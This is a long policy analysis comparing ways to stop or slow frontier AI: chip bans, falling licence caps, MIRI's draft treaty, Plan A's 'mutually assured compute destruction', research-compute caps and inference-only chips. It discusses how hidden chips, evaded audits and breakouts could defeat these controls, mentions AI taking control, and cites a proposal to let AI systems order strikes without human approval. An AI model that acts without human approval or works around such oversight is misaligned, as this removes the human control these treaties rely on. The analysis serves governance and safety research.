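Krueger's *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* (2026) argues that a treaty can fail at every clause that requires judgement or negotiation. Krueger makes this point about rules on how companies develop and use AI and does not discuss a licence market, but it applies there too.

Under a full ban, any working AI chip is a violation. An inspector who finds one does not need to know who owns it, what it is running or when its licence expires. Under a cap, inspectors have to match each chip to a licence and a site while companies trade licences and replace broken hardware. If they could not account for 1% of 10 million licensed chips, 100,000 would be missing. Krueger warns that if the United States genuinely lost a shipment of chips and China did not believe it, the agreement might collapse and the dispute could quickly escalate to war.

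A ban still has to define an AI chip. AI chips are fairly easy to distinguish today, because an H100 costs $40,000 according to Astral Codex Ten, far more than a phone or laptop, and hundreds of small chips linked together are a poor substitute. But if the treaty allowed inference-only chips, inspectors would again have to tell permitted hardware from forbidden hardware, and the ban would lose much of its simplicity.

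Plan A, proposed by the AI Futures Project, relies partly on regulators to slow the discovery of better algorithms. A commenter on the plan's announcement doubts that such a system could slow progress more than twofold, and trusts governments much more with chips, factories and EUV machines because they are physical objects. The commenter imagines an Indian company whose new training data make its model subtly smarter, though standard benchmarks do not show it. An American agency of 200 people hears about this from academics while also handling complaints about bias and about an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time the agency has spoken to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the technique.

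A ban and a falling cap both control physical objects, but they differ in their politics and their effect on the market. Under a ban, there are no licence holders to lobby for an extension and no treasuries that depend on auction revenue. Nobody can hold down licence prices or buy licences to shut out a competitor. The government that signs the treaty also carries out the cuts. A five-year schedule always runs past at least one American presidential election, and whoever won would have to make the last cuts, which matter most for safety.

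Chip companies would still lobby against a ban before it took effect and for its repeal afterwards. But repeal would be worth less to them if the factories no longer existed. The commenter estimates that if governments also destroyed the equipment for making EUV machines and dispersed the engineering teams, rebuilding the supply chain and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. Countries could use that time to revive the agreement.

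In the forum discussion of *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it*, Krueger suggests comparing policies by imagining a magic wand that can make governments adopt a policy but cannot make anyone obey it. A critic objects that a policy can be hard for reasons other than enforcement. Someone could accept that regulation is harder to enforce than a ban and still prefer it for its benefits. The magic wand is a fair way to compare how well two treaties would hold, but it leaves out how likely governments are to sign either.

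### Lost services and compensation

People would lose more than Krueger suggests. Krueger says they would mainly give up AI itself, because phones and laptops have improved little in recent years. But Knaan Harpaz points out that people also use data-centre GPUs for scientific computing, weather modelling, medical imaging and financial modelling. TSMC also makes phone processors on its advanced production lines, so closing those lines would affect new phones unless manufacturers went back to older designs.

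A milder version would remove every GPU but allow inference-only chips. If manufacturers delivered these chips as fast as in the earlier five-year schedule, the chips would cover a third of demand after one year and 58% after two. Under the falling cap, licensed GPUs would meet the rest. Krueger's own plan would provide no substitute for the GPUs, because it would also close the factories that could make inference-only chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would instead limit training and keep current AI services running.

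Paying for the chips would be expensive but possible. At the earlier illustrative price of $12,000 each, 20 million H100-equivalents would cost $240 billion and 50 million would cost $600 billion. Both totals are less than the world was spending on AI chips and data centres each year. Krueger's high price for unaccounted-for chips might lead owners to hide chips from the first collection and claim the higher payment later, but nobody could make new chips to sell once the factories had closed.

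The damage to share prices would be much larger. Knaan Harpaz puts the value of S&P 500 companies with medium or high exposure to AI at about $20 trillion. A 10% fall would be a loss of $2 trillion, more than three times the cost of all 50 million chips. AI investment accounted for 20% to 40% of American economic growth in 2025, and Knaan Harpaz expects a halt to cause a severe market correction and probably a recession.

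Knaan Harpaz sees this as a reason to hurry, because stopping in 2023 would have cost only tens of billions in venture capital and the cost keeps rising. A reader replied that it is not obvious how fast the cost is growing, and that public worry about wages is growing too, which could make a halt politically easier.

The commenter on Plan A argued that the plan's initial shutdown would also cause a crash, perhaps 30–50% as large as the one from dismantling the supply chain, because investors would not know whether the shutdown would end. Another participant thought the difference between the two crashes would be larger, since a delay of a century should cost investors far more than a delay of ten years. A falling cap would probably do less damage than a full ban, because chipmakers could still sell inference-only chips.

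### Hidden chips in a disarmed world

One of Plan A's authors replied to the commenter that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but raised the problem of a secret project with 100,000 GPUs. Such a project would matter little in a world full of legal chips, but it might have a real advantage if everyone else had given theirs up. The author imagines that by 2040 the project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient, so its GPUs can do what would have taken 1 to 10 million GPUs in 2030. In this scenario, the project is a few years from automating AI research while negotiations over how to restart AI development drag on.

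The commenter doubts that the United States or China would try this if both feared AI enough to destroy their own factories, and thinks no one else could hide 100,000 GPUs. The commenter gives spies a better than 70% chance of finding the project and thinks other countries would then probably bomb it. The hidden GPUs would wear out after about five years, with no replacements. A government with a smarter AI would also still need factories and robots to turn it into military power. Under Plan A it could try to seize existing computing power and robots, but if there were none, it would have to build them where others could see.

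The weakest of these replies is that chips wear out, since Google's oldest chips have reportedly lasted longer and a secret project could store spares. Another participant also rejects the first reply, arguing that fear of AI might lead both countries to agree on stricter limits, but each would still gain by secretly exceeding them. The commenter answers that countries sometimes keep their promises even when they would gain by cheating.

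The falling cap also has this problem. A hidden stock of 100,000 GPUs would equal 1% of a 10-million-unit cap and 5% of the cap after four years. After five years, those GPUs would be the only working AI chips in the world. Immediate removal would reach that point sooner. The falling cap gives inspectors five more years to look for hidden chips, but it also gives owners more time to divert chips.

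Plan A would let computing power build up, a danger that Davidson compares to dry tinder. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that the total would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Compared with that growth, 100,000 hidden GPUs are a small risk.

### The political will it would take

No government has proposed anything close to Krueger's plan. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department had set rules, and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill regulates AI systems, so companies would keep their chips.

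In *Trump's Anthropic Action Proves International AI Moratorium Is Possible*, Krueger (2026) finds encouragement in the Trump administration's export controls on Anthropic. But the United States could restrict one of its own companies without China's consent and without destroying anything. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues, however, that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud access could make a halt effective even if some countries did not join.

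Mattila objects that such controls would give governments extraordinary power over information and private business, and that those who want the controls bear the burden of proof. Krueger replies that the alternatives are worse. If dangerous AI gets cheap enough to run anywhere, he argues, governments will have to either watch what everyone does on every computer or let people use it freely. He also fears that a government surprised by an AI disaster would bomb other countries' data centres.

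The Plan A author who raised the problem of hidden GPUs thinks that governments willing to adopt that plan might well be willing to dismantle the supply chain too. Any of these treaties would require the United States and China to open their data centres to inspection, which neither has offered to do. If a disaster changed their minds, their willingness might not last, and a ban could take effect while an authority was still counting chips for its first licence auction. But governments acting in such haste would destroy factories that they could not replace for a decade or more.

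## The case for keeping the chips and controlling their use

Governments could avoid destroying chips and factories if they could reliably check what the chips were doing. Published versions of this idea range from a treaty that might stop large training runs for decades to a limit on research that companies could adopt within weeks.

### A treaty that limits training runs

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, leaves the chips in service and limits what anyone may train on them:

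| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The treaty cannot recall those models, so it would limit how much people can improve them. Its technical body could make exceptions to its rules for work such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests.

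Grok 4's training run was about 500 times the size of the largest run permitted by the MIRI researchers' draft. They set the limit low because nobody can predict how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms get more out of each FLOP. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, and runs that need approval may use only techniques on an approved list.

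Governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Governments would update the register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

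Occasional inspections would not be enough, because on the earlier assumptions the largest data centre of May 2026 could perform 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and repeat Grok 4's training run in 19 days. MIRI's draft therefore provides for continuous checks. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to check that the declarations were accurate. The technical body could also slow the links between chips, which hampers training more than inference. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

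Chip production could continue wherever inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. The technical body would normally approve chip sales between member countries and refuse sales to outsiders, which gives countries a reason to join. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the agreement of both the United States and China, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. The two governments could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, allowing enough to replace old ones and modestly expand the total stock.

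MIRI's researchers considered destroying the chips instead. They accept that destroying them would give more warning of a breakout. But they think inspectors can track chips and check their use, so they doubt that the extra warning is "clearly worth the cost of shutting off all AI chips".

### Are the checks ready?

According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), governments could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special verification hardware in each data centre, and a separate data centre that both sides trust to examine sensitive data without revealing it.

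Those tools are not ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites until the tools were ready. If so, many of the chips would have to be switched off at first, even under a plan meant to keep them running. The falling cap would have the same difficulty in its first years, because inspectors would have to confirm that 10 million licensed chips were being used only to serve customers.

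Inference may also need limits. MIRI's researchers say it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing model is not doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not capable enough to speed up AI research much, but that judgement already looks dated. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) discuss rules that would make companies use only older models for AI research. Ideally, they would combine this delay with a cap on research computing. A phase-out would not solve this problem either, because a model could do AI research on an inference-only chip.

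### Chips within a rival's reach

Plan A lets AI keep improving, but slowly and in public. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies must publish all their AI research, so dozens of them catch up with the leaders. An international consortium decides which published algorithms are too dangerous to use.

The ceiling on AI's abilities rises in stages. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, describes rapid progress in the early 2030s, followed by a pause in the mid-2030s once models match human geniuses. Researchers use the pause to work on AI safety, and companies then deploy millions of these systems.

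The rules for hardware are more ordinary. According to Astral Codex Ten, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and anyone reselling chips would need permission. Data centres would also have to be very secure against cyberattacks. The summary gives the share of chips tracked as 98.5%.

Inspections only reveal a violation, so Plan A also gives each side a way to stop the other. In the version Forethought describes, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips work only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If one government breaks the deal, the other stops sending the messages and destroys the violator's data centres. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

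The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains at length how governments would see and destroy each other's computing power but gives no procedure for making decisions. This is a serious gap in a plan with a rising ceiling, since somebody has to decide when to raise it. MIRI's draft simply requires the United States and China to both agree to any change.

### A cap on research

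A company could also slow down without a treaty. Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies limit the share of their computing power they use to make models more capable. That work includes training, experiments, preparing data and running AI agents that help with any of these.

A company would log each job's chip-hours, the type of chip used and the person or account responsible. AI systems and staff would sort the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that do not. The company might publish the audited totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. Larsen and Dean want companies to face real liability for false reports, for example by having to include the totals in their financial disclosures.

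In Larsen and Dean's illustration, research to make models more capable falls from 64% of a company's computing power to about 20%. The share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the shares for safeguards and for other research each rise from 4% to 11%. Users would therefore get more service from the same chips, while a phase-out could leave them with too little.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (the period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors) by about a year. They think this delay would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use the year to adopt something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

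The delay is limited partly because 15% of a large company's chips is still a lot. With 15% of the chips it had in December 2025, OpenAI could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in about 55 days. The cap also allows more research computing as companies buy chips. Cutting the research share from 64% to 15% reduces research computing to less than a quarter of its previous level, but if a company's total computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, research computing returns to that level after about 18 months.

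Auditing would be difficult too. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method could not withstand companies trying hard to cheat. A company might do research on chips it had not declared, or describe the research as safety work. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% by taking extra measures. If that means 6% of the company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15%, the most the cap allowed, might really be using 21%, which is two fifths more.

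Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every way of slowing AI short of switching off the chips needs audits of how the chips are used. Without them, a company could use unmonitored chips to break rules on training, research or safety precautions. Lifland also warns against limiting only training runs, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms, and the first large run after the limit ended could bring a sudden jump in AI capability.

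These proposals have some support inside the industry. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. The paper also argues that a slowdown by American companies alone would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to copy.

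### What keeping the chips saves

The clearest saving from keeping the chips is the cost of replacing them. On the earlier illustrative figures, replacing the units retired under the five-year schedule would cost about $100 billion in total. The saving would be smaller than that, because some old chips would wear out anyway. Companies would also not have to wait for a suitable inference-only design or adapt their software to it.

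Keeping the chips would leave more computing power for safety research, which often involves training models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its growing stock of chips between customers, safety research and research to make models more capable. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. These figures depend on an assumption about how much the extra research improves safety, which nobody has measured. But if Gan is right that early research helps most, cutting the supply of chips in those years could hold back safety research when it is most useful.

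The United States would also keep a strategic advantage. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the US lead over China in AI computing power at about nine to one and considers this more important than being a few months ahead in research. With more chips, a country can run more AI systems to do research or to work in the economy or the armed forces. A cap that fell to zero would remove the part of this lead that consists of training-capable chips. American negotiators might therefore prefer controls on use, and Chinese negotiators might object to them for the same reason.

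Despite these savings, governments would have to pay for inspections for as long as the chips existed. MIRI's researchers think their treaty might need to last for decades. Under a phase-out, inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips, but they would no longer need to know how millions of legal ones were being used.

### If the agreement collapses

A government that left any of these agreements could use its chips for forbidden work at once. Forethought presses this objection against Plan A because the plan lets the stock of chips grow so much. It uses an AI Futures Project estimate, close to Larsen's earlier one, that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. As a formula,

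S = 5^(log₁₀ R)

Here R is the growth in computing power and S is how many times faster the explosion becomes. S is 25 for the 100-fold growth expected by 2033 and about 600 for the 10,000-fold growth expected by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. The government that broke the deal could also immediately use all the published algorithms that the consortium had banned.

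The figure for 2040 is probably too high. A commenter on Forethought's essay points out that some experiments take a fixed time however many chips are available. If an experiment takes a week, more computing power allows more experiments that week but does not produce any result sooner. Even so, an explosion that took a month or two would leave governments little time to respond.

The Plan A team was aware of the problem. Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay, offered criticism that *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls constructive. The team's main answer, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is mutually assured compute destruction. The team also thinks that progress through more computing power is safer than progress through better algorithms. A shortage of chips gives developers more reason to build smaller models that reason in streams of numbers nobody can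 follow, whereas plenty of chips lets them run very large models that reason in words people can read. Forethought agrees that this is a large benefit.

But Forethought doubts that the threat of destruction would work. Governments might take days to detect a violation, and the violator could copy its models elsewhere or send troops to protect its data centres. Forethought doubts even more that a government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation. Under Plan A, that fear would protect the violator, because a government that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. It would also have to destroy its rival's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

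China would have a further reason to hesitate. In 2040, the United States would have 35% of the computing power in use and China 20%. Both would also have some chips in storage, split between them in nearly the same proportions as before the deal. If both lost the chips in use, only the stored chips would remain, and the American advantage would rise to ten to one, from less than two to one.

Forethought suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would conflict with the principle of human involvement that Trump and Xi accepted in November.

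Forethought would rather stop adding chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that approach proved too dangerous, but would find it very hard to destroy a huge stock they had come to depend on. But algorithms can leak to secret projects much more easily than chips can.

The objection is weaker against MIRI's treaty, which restricts research and lets governments limit chip production. But the treaty could still leave a large stock of chips in place. The falling cap would leave 2 million H100-equivalents after four years. If the treaty left 50 million, an explosion after a collapse would be about nine times faster, according to the formula.

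### What a falling cap could borrow

A treaty with a falling cap could start with MIRI's register. After 120 days of declarations and inspections, the authority would have a much better figure for setting the first cap than today's estimates. The treaty could also adopt MIRI's rule on broken chips and require the same continuous checks at licensed sites.

Regular audits like those that Larsen and Dean propose would help the authority confirm that licensed chips were only running finished models. They would also become more useful as the cap fell. Suppose auditors can overlook 6% of the licensed chips, and a government links all of those together for a run the size of Grok 4's:

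| Chips in service (million H100-equivalents) | Chips overlooked | Time for the run (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (estimated stock, end of 2026) | 3,000,000 | 5 |
| 10 (first cap) | 600,000 | 24 |
| 4 (end of year 3) | 240,000 | 60 |
| 2 (end of year 4) | 120,000 | 121 |

If other countries need two months to detect and stop a breakout, an audit with this margin of error is accurate enough from the end of year three. If the whole stock were still in service, the audit would have to be about twelve times as accurate.

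This comparison assumes that a dangerous training run will always need the same amount of computation. It may come to need less, which is why MIRI's limits on research matter. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, it falls 81-fold in four years, while the cap falls only fivefold. The last 2 million chips could then train a model as capable as Grok 4 in about two hours, compared with a day and a half for the original 10 million at the start. Progress might slow as researchers lost chips for their experiments, but a falling cap without limits on research could still give less warning each year until almost the end of the phase-out.

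Some features of Plan A would fit badly with a phase-out. According to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the plan would auction permits for scarce automation capacity and pay the proceeds to citizens. If chip licences funded such a payment, voters as well as treasuries would have a reason to want the licences extended.

MIRI's research rules would also need an exception. Its draft treaty restricts the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, and the treaty's technical body would either ban such work or allow it under monitoring. A phase-out depends on inference-only chips improving quickly, so the treaty would have to permit that work while stopping engineers from making the chips better at training.

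## Whether a chip can serve models but not train them

The phase-out needs a replacement chip that can answer users' requests without adding to the risk of a breakout. Chipmakers already sell "inference chips", but the label only means they are good at this task, and most could probably train models too, if more slowly. The surest way to prevent training is to build one finished model permanently into the chip's circuits. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, has done this with a small model.

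### What training needs

In a simplified layer of a model, the chip multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W to get the output y:

y = Wx

Inference repeats this from the first layer to the last, which engineers call the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which starts from the error in the model's prediction and returns through the layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers g, which shows how the error would change if each number in y changed. The chip then calculates

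Wᵀg and gxᵀ

Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Wᵀg carries the error back to the previous layer, and gxᵀ shows how the error depends on each weight in W. The software then subtracts a small multiple of gxᵀ from W. For each token, the forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per weight and the backward pass about 4.

Training also requires the chip to store each layer's input x until the backward pass returns to that layer, and to overwrite the old weights with new ones. It needs more precise numbers too, because a 4-bit format can represent only 16 values and most small adjustments to the weights would be lost in rounding. Developers therefore usually keep a second, 32-bit copy of the weights.

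The most common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory per weight, while inference uses one or two. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.1 terabytes for training, plus memory for the stored inputs, but only 70 to 140 gigabytes to run.

The heavy traffic between chips comes from sharing the adjustments to the weights. If several groups of chips each train a copy of that model on different text, each group has about 140 gigabytes of adjustments to share at every step, assuming 16-bit numbers.

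### What a designer could remove

The backward pass is the hardest part to remove, because a chip that can multiply any two matrices can calculate Wᵀg for the backward pass as well as Wx for the forward pass. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers using software controls to block the backward pass, but rates their feasibility as low, estimates that they would take 2 to 15 years to develop, and warns that they may be impossible. Researchers have also adjusted language models using only forward passes, though far less efficiently.

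Removing high-precision arithmetic would be easier, since many models run well with 4-bit weights. But inference still needs higher-precision numbers for some steps, and developers already do much of the multiplication in training with 8-bit numbers. Less memory would make a chip worse at training, but also at long conversations, because it has to store intermediate results for every earlier token.

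A manufacturer could also build the limit on fast links into the chip, instead of leaving it to a licence term. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this as moderately feasible, with three to five years of development, but notes that better methods of training over slow connections could make it ineffective.

That leaves the writable weights. A chip whose weights cannot be changed cannot train a new model, however fast its arithmetic or its links.

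*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of inference-only chips in general as "medium" and estimates that they would take one to four years to develop. It warns that some existing inference chips could be repurposed for training with little effort, so future ones would have to be deliberately designed to be bad at training. Some current designs may already be bad enough because they perform operations in an inflexible order, but a government planning a breakout would work hard to get around that.

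OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, suggests that the upper end of this range is realistic. OpenAI describes a nine-month path from design to production. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to the finished design, and expect most of the early output at the end of 2027. On that timeline, it would take more than three years to go from first hiring to most of the early output, even though nobody tried to make this inference chip useless for training.

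### From flexible to fixed

Amazon's Inferentia is at the flexible end of the range. Its second generation uses the same type of processing core as Trainium, Amazon's training chip, and owners can load any weights. The warning about repurposing uses Inferentia as its example, citing a 2023 blog post on using it for training.

Jalapeño is flexible too. Shan and colleagues call it a general inference chip, and OpenAI's engineers have used it to run a fluid simulation and the video game *Doom*. Its peak speed on 4-bit numbers is about three quarters that of a similar-sized piece of Nvidia's new Rubin chip, and its fast links can join 2,048 chips. With these features, it could probably train large models, although OpenAI designed it for inference.

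Groq, an American company, took a more restrictive approach. Its software fixes the timing of every operation in advance, and its first chip had only about 230 megabytes of memory, all on the chip. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about 35 of these chips. Training it at 16 bytes per weight would take more than 550, before counting the stored inputs. The small memory makes training expensive but does not prevent it, and later chips can have more. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology for a reported $20 billion, and the following March Nvidia introduced the Groq 3 processor, according to SiliconANGLE.

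Taalas's first chip, the HC1, is at the fixed end. It stores the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta, in permanent memory. Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip generates 17,000 tokens per second for each user, nearly ten times the previous best, and uses a tenth of the power. The company made these measurements itself. Taalas lists a 2.5-kilowatt server that holds ten HC1 cards at about 200 watts each, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026).

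Taalas can put a new model on the chip in two months. It changes only two of the chip's roughly 100 metal layers and leaves the silicon underneath as it was, according to AI Central.

| Chip | Can owners change the weights? | Main obstacle to training |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Inferentia | Yes | Lower speed |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Yes | None apparent |
| Groq, first generation | Yes | Very little memory per chip |
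| Taalas HC1 | Only small additions | Permanent weights |

The HC1's model is far smaller than the leading ones, and Taalas stored its weights with only 3 or 6 bits each, which made its answers somewhat worse. The next generation, HC2, uses a standard 4-bit format. Each chip should hold up to 20 billion weights, so a trillion-weight model would need about 50 chips. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights.

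Taalas planned to have a leading model running on HC2 chips by winter 2026. Before then, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, agreed to buy the company. The purchase closed on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, nearly half of which depends on later conditions (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). AMD (2026) plans to combine the technology with its own GPUs, but how it will do so was still unclear according to LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026). A system that needs a GPU beside every fixed-weight chip would not help a phase-out, so a treaty would have to give AMD a reason to sell the chips separately.

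### Inference chips in reinforcement learning

A chip that cannot train a model can still help other chips train one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Developers use this to teach models to reason and write code. At Grok 4's launch in 2025, xAI indicated that it had used about as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on initial training.

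Producing the attempts is ordinary inference. It takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token, and learning from that token takes about 6. But GPUs produce tokens inefficiently, because they spend much of the time waiting for memory. Suppose they reach 5% of their peak speed when producing tokens and 40% when adjusting the weights. The time they spend on each token is then in proportion to

2 / 0.05 = 40 for producing it

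6 / 0.40 = 15 for learning from it

Producing tokens takes up 73% of the time in this example. The developers of OpenRLHF, an open-source program for reinforcement learning, put the share at about 80%. If inference-only chips produced the tokens, the GPUs in the example could finish the reinforcement learning about 3.7 times faster.

This would shorten a breakout. On the earlier assumptions, 200,000 H100-equivalents would take 72 days to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. If half of that time is spent on reinforcement learning, and inference-only chips generate the tokens for it, the run takes about 46 days. To prevent a breakout within two months, the treaty would then have to cut the stock of training-capable chips to below about 150,000 H100-equivalents, instead of 240,000.

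Google has designed an inference chip that is also meant for reinforcement learning, a form of training. Quartz (2026) reports that until 2026 each generation of Google's chips used one design for both training and inference. For the eighth generation, Google introduced a separate chip for each, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the inference version, the TPU 8i, as "Optimized for inference and reinforcement learning". Both chips run the same programming frameworks, according to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, so developers can easily divide a job between them.

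The same issue came up in the American dispute over Nvidia's H20. Nvidia designed the chip for China after the United States tightened its export rules in 2023. Those rules limited arithmetic speed but not memory speed. The H20 therefore has only about 15% of the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, but it reads its memory about 19% faster. Researchers at the Institute for Progress estimated that it was more than 20% faster than the H100 at some inference tasks.

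In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export the H20, which stopped sales, but in July it said it would grant the licences. Twenty former officials and policy specialists objected in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, arguing that the H20 would help China develop leading models because inference had become so important to AI progress. Nvidia and its supporters in the administration replied that the chip was well behind Nvidia's best and that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei.

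The H20 can also train models directly, though it would take more than a million of them to match the 160,000 H100s in the earlier illustration. The critics' argument about inference would apply even if the H20 could not train models at all. A treaty that certified chips by arithmetic speed alone would repeat the mistake in the 2023 rules.

Reinforcement learning needs chips that can load new weights often, because each round of attempts should come from a recent version of the model. A fixed-weight chip cannot load new weights, except as small additions to its model. Like any chip that runs a capable model, it could still generate text for training a different model.

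A less drastic design would let owners change the weights, but only rarely. A company that serves customers may replace its model every few weeks, whereas reinforcement learning may need new weights every few minutes. The chip could require a code from the treaty authority to load new weights, and the authority would issue one code a month. This lock would have to withstand attacks by governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes similar locks on today's chips as "very unlikely to be secure against state actors" without extra safeguards such as cameras.

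### The cost of a permanent model

Permanent weights also mean that an owner has to buy new chips to run a new model. In the earlier licence example, the price of an inference-only chip came to $4,000 a year over its life. If the chip could work for four years but its model is useful for only one, the cost rises to $16,000 a year, which is more than the chip earns.

Taalas's chips may be cheap enough to make up for this. Bajic says the HC1 system costs a twentieth as much to build as the alternatives. If the price were also a twentieth, each yearly replacement chip would cost only $800. But Bajic's figure is for a small model with very compressed weights, and the saving may be smaller for a leading model spread over 50 chips.

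Designing the new version should not cost much either. A Taalas executive told The Next Platform that, in reasonable volumes, training a model costs 100 times as much as adapting the chip to it. The Next Platform adds that customers get attached to models and complain when a company replaces one. Fixed-weight chips would suit a world where a treaty limits training better than they suit today's market, because there would be fewer new models to switch to.

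Safety fixes would still be a problem. Suppose researchers find that a widely used model will explain how to make a dangerous pathogen if users phrase the request in a certain way. A company that serves the model from GPUs can train a corrected version and load it the same day. A company using fixed-weight chips would wait two months for the first new cards, and longer for enough to replace its whole fleet. In the meantime it could filter requests and replies with a separate program, or turn the model off.

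The HC1 does allow some changes. It can store low-rank adapters, which are small matrices that modify the effect of the permanent ones. If W is a permanent matrix, the chip calculates with

W + BA

Here B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter has about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many. Training such an adapter on other hardware and loading it into the chip could teach the model to refuse the dangerous request.

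An adapter could also teach the model to comply with such requests, or give it a new skill. Owners who can replace adapters freely can use the chip for a limited form of reinforcement learning, in which GPUs update the adapter and the fixed-weight chip produces the next attempts. A treaty could require the authority to approve each adapter, with a fast procedure for urgent fixes.

One large advantage of permanent weights is that they would slow a breakout. A government that secretly trained a more capable model could run it on millions of chips within hours if its data centres were full of programmable inference chips. If they contained fixed-weight chips instead, it would have to manufacture new ones, which takes at least two months and requires a chip factory that inspectors may be watching.

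### What a certification test would have to measure

The treaty authority would have to certify a chip as inference-only before it could be sold without a licence. The test would have to measure how well the chip can train models, rather than just whether it can, because many chips can train poorly and even these are dangerous in large enough numbers.

The total training capacity of the unlicensed chips is

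T = n × e

At the end of the illustrative five-year schedule, 24.9 million units of inference-only capacity are in service. To keep their combined training capacity below the earlier threshold of 240,000 H100-equivalents, each unit has to train at less than about 1% of an H100's speed. If reinforcement learning on inference chips lowers the threshold to 150,000, each unit has to train at less than 0.6% of that speed.

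If a government could link 24.9 million chips that each trained at 10% of an H100's speed, they would equal about 2.5 million H100s and could repeat Grok 4's training run in about six days, even though one such chip might seem harmless in a laboratory. Neither Inferentia nor Jalapeño looks likely to pass a 1% test. Groq's approach might come closer if the test counted the cost of the extra chips needed for their memory. The HC1 would pass easily on training new models.

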